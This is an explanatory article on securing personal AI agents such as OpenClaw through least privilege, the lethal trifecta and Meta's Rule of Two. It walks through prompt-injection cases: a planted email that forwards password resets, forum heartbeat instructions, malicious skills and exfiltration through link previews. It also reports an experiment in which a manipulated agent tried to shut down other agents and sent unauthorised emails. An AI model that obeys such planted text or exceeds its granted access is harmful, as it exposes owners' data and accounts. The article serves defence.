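# Least-privilege design for personal AI agents and the lethal trifecta

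## What personal agents and agent forums are, and why their permissions matter

A personal agent is a language model that is connected to tools and one person's accounts and acts for that person, often unsupervised. A language model by itself only produces text. The software around it turns some of that text into actions, such as sending an email or running a command on the owner's computer. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents in general as semi- or fully automated applications driven by a language model, and identifies the library of tools as what distinguishes them from earlier chatbots. Since the start of 2026, hobbyists have set up very large numbers of personal agents, many with an open-source program called OpenClaw. Some of these agents also write on Moltbook, a forum where AI agents post and comment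 while people observe.

### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop, which OpenClaw's *Agent loop* describes for that program. When a message arrives, the software sends the model standing instructions, the conversation so far, the new message and descriptions of the available tools. The model then produces either an answer or a tool call, a short structured request such as "search the calendar for 'dentist'". The software runs the tool, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. According to GoDaddy's *How does OpenClaw work*, this cycle can repeat several times before the agent gives a final answer, and when a tool fails, the model receives the error and determines the next step.

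Suppose an owner writes, "Move my dentist appointment to next week." The agent makes four tool calls to look up the appointment in the calendar, search the mailbox for the dental practice, open the practice's last email and send a reply. The model then has that email, which someone other than the owner wrote, in its context alongside the owner's request.

Permissions matter because, according to OpenClaw's *Tools and plugins*, "everything the agent does beyond generating text happens through tools." OpenClaw applies its tool policy before each call to the model, and if the policy removes a tool, the model does not receive that tool's description. Unlike an instruction to behave well, this kind of limit holds whatever the model has read.

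### OpenClaw

Peter Steinberger started OpenClaw as a weekend project in Austria and renamed it twice, from Clawdbot to Moltbot to OpenClaw. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reported in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* that the two-month-old project had over 114,000 stars (a kind of public bookmark) on the code-sharing site GitHub.

OpenAI hired Steinberger in February 2026, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenClaw would move to a foundation (Mijares Torres, 2026, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*). OpenClaw now belongs to that foundation, an American non-profit with its own staff. Steinberger still makes the technical decisions while working at OpenAI, which is also a major donor. By the foundation's own count, owners were creating 4.5 million new agents a week in mid-2026.

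The program runs continuously on the owner's machine. It connects to messaging services such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Signal, so the owner can text the agent. OpenClaw advertises it for checking inboxes, coordinating calendars and automating recurring tasks. Its built-in tools can run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), change files, operate a web browser and send messages. It keeps long-term memory in ordinary text files, which survive a restart.

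Owners extend the agent with skills, which are packages of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that the software loads into the text the model reads. Users share thousands of skills on ClawHub, a public registry. The model tends to follow a skill's instructions because the owner chose to install it, and any scripts can do whatever the agent's permissions allow, including theft.

The heartbeat makes an OpenClaw agent act at regular intervals without a message from anyone. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* gives the default interval as 30 minutes, or an hour with some kinds of login. At each beat, the software instructs the model to read a file named HEARTBEAT.md, if there is one, and to follow it strictly. The file is a plain-text checklist that the agent can edit. By default, the heartbeat runs in the agent's main session, so anything the agent fetches during it enters the same conversation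 as the owner's private requests. The software also doesn't send the result to any messaging channel unless the owner chooses one, so an agent can work through its list all day without its owner hearing of it.

### Moltbook

Moltbook opened in late January 2026. It resembles Reddit, with posts, comments, votes and topic communities. Matt Schlicht built it largely with an AI assistant and "didn't write one line of code", according to Cyprus Mail's *Meta acquires AI agent social network Moltbook* (2026). Meta bought the site in March 2026 and brought Schlicht and his co-founder, Ben Parr, into its AI research division.

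Estimates of Moltbook's population vary with the method. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. The site had about 1.5 million registered accounts in its first week or so, but the security firm Wiz traced these to only some 17,000 people, according to *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots* (Nolan, 2026). Nolan also reported that the site had no check to tell a real agent from a simple script.

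An agent joins Moltbook when its owner sends it a one-line message asking it to read the file skill.md at moltbook.com and follow the instructions. The file contains shell commands that download Moltbook's skill into the agent's skills folder, then commands for registering an account and reading and writing posts. When the agent registers, it receives an API key, which is a password for programs. It then sends its owner a link to claim the account, and the owner confirms the claim with a public post on X.

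The skill file's next instruction is for the agent to add an item to its heartbeat list. Under this item, the agent is to fetch heartbeat.md from the Moltbook site "and follow it" if at least four hours have passed since the last visit.

Outside text therefore reaches the agent by two routes. Anyone with an account can write a post that the agent may read. Whoever controls the website can also change heartbeat.md, and every agent that has kept the item in its list will fetch the new version within hours, with standing instructions to follow it. Willison wrote that he hoped the site's owner would never abuse this and that nobody would break into the site. An automated scan on ClawHub rated the arrangement high-risk for the same reasons.

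The worry about a break-in was reasonable. Wiz found a key in the code of Moltbook's website that let anyone read and change almost everything in the main database. An outsider could have rewritten posts before agents read them. Moltbook closed the hole after Wiz reported it.

### Why a model cannot reliably tell whose instructions it is reading

Before a model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The owner's request and a web page the agent has just fetched go into the same sequence of tokens, and the model predicts what comes next. "There is only ever 'next token'," an official of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*.

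In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that the agent will read, and the agent follows them as if its owner had given them. Willison coined the term by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by passing the command and the data to the database separately, but language models offer no such separation.

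Developers try to make models distinguish instructions from data. They train models to give less weight to instructions inside documents, and they label outside text as untrusted. OpenClaw, for instance, wraps such text in boundary markers and removes strings that could pass for the start of a new speaker's turn. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* objects that all these methods impose the distinction on a technology that does not make it. It prefers to view the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a helper with real authority that an outsider can persuade to use that authority on the outsider's behalf.

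The labels and the training do help. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* cites a 2026 contest in which people made 272,000 attacks on agents in 41 scenarios. Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both of which now have newer successors. The organisers counted an attack as successful only if the agent did the harmful thing and also concealed it from the user. This understates the risk for an agent that runs unattended, because nobody is there to notice an attack even if the agent doesn't conceal it. The same page reports published success rates above 80% against the best defences once human attackers adapt to them.

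Even the lowest of these figures can add up to a large risk over repeated attacks. Suppose an agent visits a forum six times a day and meets one attack on each visit, and each attack has an independent 0.5% chance of working. Over 30 days, the chance that at least one works is about 59%. Real attacks will not arrive so regularly, but the chance of at least one success still rises with the number of attempts.

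In a prompt injection, a third party plants text for the model to read, and the victim is the user. People often confuse this with jailbreaking, in which the person typing to the model tries to get it to break its own rules, for example to get a recipe for napalm. The main result of a jailbreak may be embarrassment for the company that made the model. Willison complains that developers who confuse the two dismiss prompt injection as somebody else's problem.

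### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, June 2025) turned this weakness into a rule about which tools to combine. The trifecta is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally.

Willison starts from the fact that models follow instructions in content, wherever the content comes from. Anyone who can put text in front of an agent can therefore try to instruct it. If the agent can also access private data and send data out, an attacker can tell it to fetch private data and send it to them. The attacker needs no password, only a message that the model obeys. The theft requires all three capabilities, so it fails if the agent can't read the attacker's text, has no access to private data, or has no way to send data out.

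An example agent runs on a home computer, reads and sends its owner's email, reads the calendar, browses the web, runs shell commands and visits Moltbook every four hours. An attacker sends the owner an email addressed to the assistant, claiming that the owner wants all password-reset emails forwarded to a certain address and asking the assistant to delete the originals. At the next heartbeat, the agent checks for urgent mail, reads the message and complies. The attacker then requests a password reset at the owner's shopping site and receives the link, while the owner sees nothing unusual in the inbox. The attack uses only the agent's email access, which supplies the whole trifecta because the mailbox holds private data, strangers can write to it, and the agent can send from it.

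An agent can also send data out without sending a message. When it loads an image from the web, it requests an address, and an attacker can get it to put stolen text in that address. The request then carries the text to the attacker's server. A link that the agent shows its owner can leak text the same way if the owner clicks on it.

Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated attacks of this kind since 2023, including ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Slack. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. The owner of a personal agent cannot count on such fixes, because no vendor oversees the combination of tools the owner has put together. Willison also distrusts products that promise to filter out 95% of attacks, because that rate counts as failure in web security. He concludes that people who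 combine tools themselves can stay safe only by avoiding the trifecta.

OpenClaw's maintainers take a milder position. They call choosing a strong model the first and easiest layer of defence, and want hard limits on anything that could go wrong in a way the owner would not accept. Willison's estimate that there was a "very good chance" of a model obeying a planted instruction looks dated given the contest results. But his argument does not depend on that estimate, and is supported by the figures for adaptive attackers. The practical problem is that his rule, taken literally, forbids an assistant that both reads and answers email, which is much of what people want one for.

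### What the trifecta leaves out, and least privilege

The trifecta describes one harm, an outsider stealing data. An agent can misunderstand "clear out the old invoices" and delete this year's without any attacker involved. A planted instruction to wipe the disk can work if the agent reads untrusted content and has shell access, even if it cannot access private data or send anything out. If an agent ever acted on aims of its own, it would not need a hostile message to prompt it.

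Irregular's *Lessons from Moltbook and OpenClaw* widens the trifecta to cover some of this. It replaces private data with authority of any kind, and outbound communication with any action that has outside effects. Meta's Rule of Two similarly counts the power to change things. Irregular's most specific worry is that an agent could copy a malicious post into its heartbeat file, HEARTBEAT.md. The agent would then treat the post as a standing order from its owner at every heartbeat, even after the original post was gone.

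The principle of least privilege applies to all of these cases. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists it among the rules for designing secure systems, and says that every program and every user should work with the fewest privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from accidents, bugs and attacks. For example, an agent without permission to delete invoices cannot delete them, whatever causes it to try.

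Least privilege doesn't prevent misuse of a privilege that the job requires, so an agent whose task is to answer email can still send a bad answer. Applying it also requires someone to say what the job is. That is easy for a payroll program but hard for a personal agent, whose owner may ask for anything at any hour and is tempted to grant every permission in advance. The trifecta gives such an owner more specific guidance, because it identifies permissions that are dangerous together even when there is a good reason for each.

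### Forum talk and the tools behind it

Within days of Moltbook's opening, agents there had produced a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism and manifestos against humanity. Some appeared to demand encrypted spaces closed to human observers. Much of this was for show. The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent 'social network'* reports that people staged one of the best-known posts, in which an agent seemed to be rallying others to invent a language humans could not read.

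However, it makes little difference to an agent reading such a post who wrote it or whether they meant it. If a post calls on agents to strike, an agent with only a Moltbook key can do no more than post text, such as a reply agreeing. If the example agent took the same post as an instruction, it could leave its owner's mail unanswered, email the appeal to everyone in the address book, or write the strike into its own heartbeat file. If an agent wrote the post, it may have similar tools. The consequences depend partly on how readily the models act on such posts, and an owner has little control over that beyond choosing the model. They also depend on the tools the agents can use, which the owner can limit. To judge how much protection that gives, the owner first needs to find out what the agent can already do.

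## Listing what an agent can read, reach and do

An owner can find out what an agent can already do by making an inventory. It lists every tool the model can call, every account those tools can sign in to, every installed skill and every scheduled job. For each entry, the owner asks one question about each capability in the lethal trifecta:

- **Private data:** can this show the model anything the owner would not publish?
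- **Untrusted content:** can this show the model text that someone else wrote or could change?
- **Outbound communication:** can this make anything leave the computer, even a request for a web page?

The list should describe what the access permits, even if the owner wanted it for something narrower. Someone may connect a mailbox only to get a morning summary, but if the login also permits sending, the mailbox counts as outbound communication. It also helps to note which entries let the agent delete, buy or change things, because the trifecta does not cover that kind of damage.

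Asking the agent for the list is not enough, because the model receives a description of the shell tool but no list of the files and programs the shell can reach. OpenClaw has commands that read the settings directly. `openclaw exec-policy show` prints the rules for running commands and can preview the tools in a particular session. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* warns that a tool in the preview may still fail to run, and that one missing from the preview may still be available. `openclaw sandbox explain` prints where commands will run. The owner must then check the skills folder, the heartbeat file and the scheduled jobs by hand, and check at each online service what the agent's login permits.

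### The example agent's inventory

The table assumes that the example agent runs on OpenClaw's default settings and that its owner talks to it over Telegram.

| Entry | Private data | Untrusted content | Outbound communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email account | Yes: the whole mailbox | Yes: anyone can write to it | Yes: it can send |
| Calendar, read-only | Yes: appointments and contacts | Yes: invitations | No |
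| Web browser | Yes, where the owner is signed in | Yes: any page | Yes: forms and web addresses |
| Shell | Yes: every file the owner's login can open | Yes: anything it downloads | Yes: it can upload files |
| Moltbook skill | Only its own API key | Yes: posts, comments and the site's instructions | Yes: posts and comments |
| Heartbeat list | Yes: it runs in the owner's main conversation | Yes: it fetches instructions from Moltbook | Only through other tools |
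| Memory files | Yes | Yes, if the agent saved outside text | No |
| Past conversations | Yes | Yes: text that earlier sessions fetched | No |
| Telegram chat with the owner | Yes | Yes, if the owner forwards other people's text | Yes, if the owner clicks a link |

Email and the shell each supply the whole trifecta. The Moltbook skill gives access to almost nothing worth stealing, and the calendar cannot send anything, so each looks fairly safe alone. Together they complete the trifecta, because a malicious instruction in a Moltbook post can lead the agent to read the calendar and publish its data in a comment.

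Removing one tool therefore rarely removes a capability. If the owner withdraws the agent's permission to send email, a planted instruction can no longer make it forward password-reset messages. But the instruction could still make it copy the reset link into a web address and request that address with the browser or the shell, or post the link on Moltbook. Similarly, disconnecting the mailbox may not stop the agent from reading email, because the shell may still be able to open messages that a mail program has stored on the computer.

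The shell is the hardest entry to fill in, because it also reaches accounts that the owner never connected to the agent. OpenClaw keeps WhatsApp logins, model-service keys and transcripts of past conversations on disk, and warns that any person or program with access to those files can read the transcripts. Other programs also leave credentials on the machine. *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a new setup process that begins by scanning the machine for AI logins the owner already has. This is convenient for the owner, but a planted instruction could make the agent use its shell to search the same places.

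### Entries that owners miss

An agent also reads text from people who never message it, but many owners consider only who can message it. By default, OpenClaw gives an unknown sender a pairing code and ignores the message until the owner approves that person. This check doesn't cover emails, attachments, web pages and pasted logs, which OpenClaw lists as routes for prompt injection even when only the owner can talk to the agent.

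Calendar invitations and quoted messages belong on the same list. A stranger can write an invitation's title and description, and some calendar services display the invitation before the owner accepts it. As of May 2026, OpenClaw by default passed quoted replies and thread history to the model as received, including text from people not on the owner's allow-list. The owner can change this with a setting.

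Memory files, like the heartbeat file, can preserve a planted instruction. A later session may load a saved summary of a Moltbook post alongside the owner's preferences, with nothing to show that a stranger wrote the original post. Memory should therefore be listed as untrusted content if the agent can write to it after reading outside text.

According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, an agent running outside a sandbox on current default settings can also read, search and message the sessions of every agent on the same installation. If an owner creates a second agent for Moltbook and gives it no mailbox, it can still read the transcripts in which the first agent discussed private email, unless the owner has restricted its session tools or put it in a sandbox.

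Two built-in tools affect what the agent does later. The `cron` tool creates scheduled jobs that continue after the conversation ends, and the `gateway` tool can change some of OpenClaw's settings. OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr*, an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes a serious flaw in the `gateway` tool in versions before 2026.4.23. The developers kept a list of settings that the agent must not change, but they added new settings to the program faster than they added them to the list. A model that obeyed a planted instruction could save unsafe changes to command execution or credential forwarding, and those changes could survive a restart. The developers replaced the list with an allow-list, so an agent can now change only the few settings on it. OpenClaw still advises owners to deny both tools to any agent that handles untrusted content, which includes the example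 agent.

### Skills are both text and code

A skill needs to be marked in the inventory as both untrusted text and untrusted code. Unit 42, the research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that an attacker who gets a skill installed can use the accounts the agent is already signed in to without finding a flaw in the software.

Attackers started doing this within weeks of OpenClaw becoming popular. The security company Koi checked all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, or about 12% (*ClawHavoc*, 2026). It attributed 335 of them to what looked like a single campaign. By 16 February, Koi had counted 824 malicious skills among the more than 10,700 on ClawHub, or just under 8%. The new finds included fake security scanners.

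Most of the skills in the campaign had a professional-looking description with a "Prerequisites" section that asked the user to install a helper program first. On Windows, this was a Trojan in a password-protected archive, because antivirus scanners cannot look inside one. On a Mac, the user had to paste a command into the terminal. A disguised instruction in the command downloaded a second script, which then downloaded and ran Atomic Stealer. This program takes saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets, Telegram sessions and the keys people use to log in to other computers.

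Many of the skills were disguised as cryptocurrency tools or YouTube utilities. Seventeen were advertised as connecting the agent to Gmail, Google Calendar and other Google services, so they were aimed at owners who wanted an agent like the one in our example.

A few skills worked without a fake prerequisite. Two offered a working search of the betting site Polymarket, but one line of code among hundreds gave the attacker remote control of the computer whenever someone ran a search. Another, presented as a weather tool, read the file where the agent kept its credentials and sent the contents to an outside address. An owner who listed the weather skill as "weather: public information only" would have filled in every column incorrectly.

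Koi's figures have some limits. The company sells software that checks for malicious add-ons, and it counted published skills rather than installations. Other companies found different shares in different samples. Bitdefender, cited by Unit 42, found malicious code in about 17% of the skills it analysed. Even the lowest share is high enough that an owner should read a skill before installing it and treat any request to download something else as a reason to stop.

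Since version 2026.3.31, OpenClaw has automatically blocked plugins, and the extra software that skills depend on, when its scan finds dangerous code (OpenClaw, 2026). The scan can't inspect a program that a skill's instructions tell the owner to download from elsewhere, which is how most of the ClawHavoc skills worked. A skill can also change after installation. OpenClaw can reload an edited skill mid-session, so an agent with a shell may be able to rewrite its own skills. OpenClaw therefore tells owners to treat skill folders as trusted code and restrict who can modify them.

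### OpenClaw's trust model and defaults

OpenClaw's defaults make more sense given that its maintainers expect one trusted operator per gateway, the long-running process that holds the agent's chat connections, settings and credentials. OpenClaw now also allows for a team whose members trust each other. Everyone who can message an agent shares the authority of its tools, and anyone who can edit its settings counts as a trusted operator. People who do not trust each other need separate gateways, ideally on separate computers or user accounts.

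The maintainers describe the typical failure as "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked." They advise owners to decide first who can talk to the agent, then where it can act, and to assume that someone can manipulate the model.

The trust model suits one person giving orders to one agent. It offers less protection against people who are not operators but whose emails or forum posts reach the model. The maintainers normally close a security report without action if it shows only that a prompt injection worked, and not a way past a login, a policy or a sandbox. This is consistent with the trust model, because an agent that follows planted instructions with tools its owner granted has not bypassed any limit in the software, so the owner has to set the limits.

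OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* confirms that on a new installation, sandboxing is off and shell commands run on the gateway's own computer without prompts. The setting for command execution is `full`, so the agent can run commands that aren't on any allow-list, and the setting for asking the owner is `off`. The maintainers say they chose these defaults intentionally for a single trusted operator.

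Owners can choose a stricter mode. The `deny` mode blocks shell commands on the computer, `allowlist` runs only the commands the owner has listed, and `ask` runs listed commands and asks the owner about the rest. In `auto` mode, an automatic reviewer decides about unlisted commands and refers those it cannot safely approve to a person. If a command needs approval and OpenClaw cannot reach anyone, it refuses the command by default. OpenClaw's *Permission modes* recommends `auto` for coding agents, but the program does not start in that mode. These modes apply only to shell commands, so even in `deny` mode the example agent can still send email through a separate mail tool.

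### What changed between January and version 2.0

The defaults that matter most to the inventory have hardly changed. In January 2026, *Sandboxing*, written under the project's old name, Clawdbot, described the sandbox as optional and said that without it, tools ran on the owner's computer. Version 2.0, also numbered 2026.8.1, came out in August, and TechSpot noted that sandboxing was still off by default.

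The early settings were more misleading. Their documentation survives in CoderClaw, a project derived from OpenClaw. The setting for where commands ran defaulted to `sandbox`, but sandboxing was off, so commands ran directly on the computer, with no container and no approval. An owner who checked only that setting would have wrongly concluded that commands were sandboxed. The default is now `auto`, which runs commands on the owner's computer when there is no sandbox, and a command that specifically requests a missing sandbox fails. By May, OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* called the no-approval configuration "YOLO" and named it as the default.

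Version 2.0 mainly gave owners better controls to turn on. According to OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* (2026), each session can now have read-only, guarded, workspace or full access. Sessions created before the upgrade keep their old permissions unless someone changes them, so a hobbyist who set up an agent in January and upgraded in September may have gained nothing from the new controls.

When an owner chooses "always allow", the permission now covers only the same command with the same arguments in the same folder, and OpenClaw checks that a script has not changed since the owner reviewed it. "Always allow" permissions saved before the upgrade stop working. Owners can also see and revoke the standing permissions of recurring jobs and see how often a job has used each one, which makes these permissions easier to inventory. Pogorelec reported that the new setup process stops an installation that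 would expose OpenClaw to a network without a login.

OpenClaw has loosened its default for access between sessions. Its *Release notes* record that, soon after 2.0, unsandboxed sessions gained access to the same agent's other sessions. The current default extends that access to every agent on the gateway. An inventory made in August may be out of date even if the owner has not changed the agent since, so it is worth repeating after each major update.

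### What the built-in security audit reports

The command `openclaw security audit` checks the settings and file permissions and lists its findings, each with an identifier and a severity. The `--deep` option also tests the running gateway. In January, OpenClaw's *Security* (2026) listed four main subjects of the audit: exposed gateway logins, exposed browser control, overly broad lists of people allowed to run commands outside the sandbox, and file permissions.

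The current version checks for much more, including combinations of open access and powerful tools, plugins whose versions are not fixed, allow-lists that rely on names people can change, and smaller models that have web tools but no sandbox. Some checks catch cases where a tool has been removed but the agent can still do the same thing another way. For example, OpenClaw's *Security CLI* includes a warning for owners who have disabled the file-editing tools but left an unrestricted shell, which can edit the same files. Another warning appears when someone has configured the sandbox but never turned it on.

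OpenClaw's *Running the security audit* recommends an order for dealing with the findings. Agents that have tools and accept messages from anyone come first, followed by exposure to the public internet and remote control of the browser, then file permissions, plugins and the choice of model.

The example agent would probably avoid the audit's most urgent findings, since it takes messages only from its owner and accepts connections only from its own computer. It would get a warning about unrestricted command execution, but the maintainers describe that as a comment on the general security posture and "not proof of a bug". An owner could reasonably read such a report as good news, even though the agent still reads strangers' email and forum posts and can run shell commands. The audit helps find misconfigured settings, but the owner still needs the table to see what correctly configured tools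 can do together.

Owners can also hide findings they have accepted, and the audit then keeps a permanent notice that someone has filtered the results. If an agent hides a finding with a shell command, the ordinary approval rules apply, which by default require no approval, so the hidden findings are worth checking too.

The `--fix` option makes only a few repairs, such as closing group chats that were open to anyone and tightening file permissions. It does not disable tools, replace keys or remove skills, so the owner still has to decide what to take away from the agent.

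## Choosing which of the three capabilities to restrict

Removing any one of the three capabilities prevents data theft, but the agent's remaining uses depend on which one the owner removes. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) sets out the options and extends them to harms other than theft.

### The Rule of Two

Meta published the rule on 31 October 2025 for developers, but an owner who puts an agent together from separate tools faces the same decisions. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

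- it can process untrustworthy inputs
- it can access sensitive systems or private data
- it can change state or communicate externally

A new session starts with an empty context. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta wants a person or some other reliable check to supervise the agent. Meta presents the rule as a stopgap until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. It borrowed the idea partly from a 2019 guideline for Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. As Willison noted in *Chromium Docs* (2025), the guideline limits programmers to combining at most two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

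Meta's third property is broader than the outbound communication in Willison's trifecta because it includes changes that send nothing out. *ROPE* (2026), a paper on defending agents against prompt injection, defines a state-changing tool as one that alters the world outside the agent's context or sends data out of it. Its examples include paying, granting access, editing files and deleting emails, and it classes all other tools as read-only. By this definition, the example agent's ability to edit its memory files and heartbeat list counts as dangerous, even though the edits themselves send nothing out. *ASTELD* (2026), which classifies AI agents and uses OpenClaw as a case study, describes how a planted instruction can also make an agent install software or change system settings.

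An experiment in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) produced this kind of harm without any data theft. Someone other than the owner persuaded an agent to help write a "constitution" in an online document and link to that document from its memory file. The outsider could edit the document and used it to give the agent instructions. The agent tried to shut down other agents, removed people from a chat server and sent unauthorised emails. It also shared the document with other agents.

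Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the wider rule because it covers damage that his trifecta leaves out.

### Three versions of the example agent

Each permitted pair of properties produces a different agent.

| Version | What the agent can still do | What the owner gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Known senders only | Read and answer email from people on a list, manage the calendar, work with the owner's files | Moltbook, open web browsing, email from anyone new |
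| Forum agent | Read and post on Moltbook, research the public web | Help with email, the calendar and anything on the home computer |
| Drafts only | Read all the email and the calendar, read saved copies of web pages, write drafts | Automatic replies and bookings, forum posts, unrestricted shell commands |

The known-senders version keeps private data and the power to act, so it must exclude untrusted content. The software must remove email from strangers before the model receives it, because telling the model to ignore it would still leave the attacker's text in the context. Meta's example is a company's internal coding agent, with software that filters every data source by author.

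This is harder with a household mailbox. A new dentist, a courier and a shop are strangers until the owner adds them to the list. A friend can also forward a stranger's message, or an attacker can take over the friend's email account. Calendar invitations and saved notes need the same filtering. This version therefore works better for an agent with a narrow job, such as organising a family's appointments, than for a general assistant.

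The forum agent can read anything and post, so it must have no access to private data or sensitive systems. Meta's equivalent is a research assistant whose browser runs in a sandbox without the user's logins, and which receives little private information beyond the initial request. To turn the example agent into a forum agent, the owner would have to disconnect the mailbox, remove the agent's access to the home computer's shell, the signed-in browser, past conversations and personal memory files, and move the heartbeat out of the main conversation.

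This restriction matters little to an owner who mainly wants to watch an agent take part in Moltbook. Someone who wants a personal assistant would lose almost all of its usefulness, and may prefer to run two agents with different permissions.

The drafts-only version of the agent can read everything, but it can't send anything or make changes outside its drafts. If the owner asks it to move a dentist appointment, it finds the appointment and the dentist's last email, then drafts a reply for the owner to read and send. This takes the owner only a few seconds, but the agent can no longer finish the job overnight. Meta also allows a looser form, in which the agent sends messages to trusted recipients by itself and needs approval for the rest.

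Even a reply to the owner can leak data. The security company PromptArmor reports in *Threat Intelligence* that chat apps such as Telegram and Slack load a preview of any link in a message, which makes the same kind of request as clicking it. If a planted instruction makes the agent put private data in a link, the data can leak as soon as the reply appears. PromptArmor found that OpenClaw was exposed to this by default when used through Telegram. A drafts-only agent therefore needs a chat channel that does not load link previews.

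Email to the owner can also leak data. Willison (2026), in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, described a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent that could email its own user without approval. Those emails could contain images from outside websites, so opening an email could send data to an attacker.

### Whether a forum agent is safe without private data

Meta's original diagram labelled every permitted pair "safe". Willison objected that an agent with untrusted input and the power to change state can do harm even without access to private data or systems. He added that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

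Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the rule's second property covers any sensitive system, whether or not it holds private data. An agent without that property can freely write to and communicate with only those systems that don't matter to its user's security, such as those inside a tight sandbox. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

The reply makes the rule consistent, but the owner must then judge which systems matter. A home computer with no personal files would still count as sensitive if the agent could use it to delete another program's data or change the home network's settings. An owner who read "sensitive" as "private" would wrongly conclude that such an agent met the rule.

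The reply also covers only the user's security. A forum agent with only a Moltbook key can still spread spam or repeat a malicious post to agents that have more access, even if its owner loses nothing. Meta lists the spread of spam among the threats that the rule does not address, along with the agent's own mistakes and excessive privileges.

Meta also acknowledges that a planted instruction can still put false information in an agent's answer, and that a user may approve a warning without reading it. It therefore describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege. It also expects the rule to fit some popular uses badly, such as background processes in which asking a person would be disruptive or ineffective. An OpenClaw agent working through its heartbeat list while its owner sleeps is one such process.

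### Switching within a session

An agent can switch from one pair of properties to another during a session. In Meta's example, an agent first uses the internet without access to internal systems, then loses the ability to communicate before it gains that access. Similarly, the example agent could research hotels on the public web. The software would then cut off its network access and let it read the owner's travel emails to recommend a hotel that fits the bookings.

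The switch is one-way because web text stays in the model's context. If the software restored the network while the agent could still see the emails, an instruction on one of the hotel pages could cause the agent to send them out. The agent needs a new session before it can browse again.

A new session does not clear the agent's memory files. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* warns about planted instructions persisting in these files, but private data can persist there too. If the agent saves notes about the travel emails, its next browsing session will start with private data in the context. The owner therefore has to control what passes between sessions as well as which tools are on.

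### Why outbound communication is usually the cheapest to restrict

In June 2026, Willison called outbound communication "by far the easiest leg to restrict" without making a system much less useful. This applies to a personal agent because most of its work is reading and thinking. The agent can do nearly all of its work without sending email and leave the last step to the owner, but it fails at most of what the owner wants if it can't see the owner's email or can see only some of it.

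Restricting outbound communication also stops data theft at its final step. If the agent cannot send data out, the owner does not have to recognise the malicious email or identify every file that might be sensitive. But this prevents only data theft, so the owner must restrict deletions, purchases and changes to settings separately.

An agent whose job is to explore the web loses more of its usefulness when it is limited to a list of domains. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) argues that this limit is impractical because such an agent needs to reach many different sources. Current agent software usually asks for permission to use a whole tool, so an owner who approves "web search" approves every later request without seeing the addresses.

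Even an agent that only reads web pages can leak data through the addresses it requests. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) notes that websites commonly record these addresses, and that an agent may load one in the background without the user noticing.

An owner is unlikely to catch such a leak by reading the agent's answers. *Silent Egress* (2026) examined network traffic and found that agents could leak sensitive information through tool calls that checks on their answers missed. Logs are not much better, because even detailed ones typically show shortened addresses, according to *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*. The owner needs a control that blocks the request before it is sent.

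### Fixed rules and a model's judgement

A fixed network rule is ordinary software that checks each connection against conditions the owner has set. Its result doesn't depend on what text the model has read, so an attacker cannot use that text to get an exception. A model can instead judge whether a request looks dangerous. It can handle cases that no rule covers, but it can also make the wrong decision.

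OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) explains why such judgements are hard. Attackers now write messages that resemble ordinary office correspondence, so recognising an attack is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. One such email, which outside researchers reported in 2025, worked against ChatGPT in half of the tests with a particular user request. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. The worker's employer expects someone to mislead the worker eventually, so its systems cap the refunds.

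Persistence also helps attackers. Willison describes a study in which 14 researchers, some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking. Most of the defences originally had reported attack success rates near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the rate rose above 90% for most of the defences, and human attackers defeated all 12.

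Models have improved since then. Anthropic reported that in one benchmark, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time, while an attacker allowed 100 adaptive attempts succeeded 5–6% of the time. In August 2026, the company published a stronger result for Claude Code, its coding agent. In auto mode, a model checks the agent's actions and blocks those it considers dangerous. Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, made 720 attacks based on 72 scenarios against three newer Claude models in this mode, and none succeeded. An Anthropic employee suggested the announcement should have been called "defeating the lethal trifecta".

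Willison wanted more independent confirmation and doubted that a checking model could catch an attack hidden in a software package that looked legitimate. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports a different test, in which the security researcher Johann Rehberger started by asking Claude Code to summarise a web page. In up to 80% of his attempts, it ran an attacker's code. Anthropic told him that the software was working as designed.

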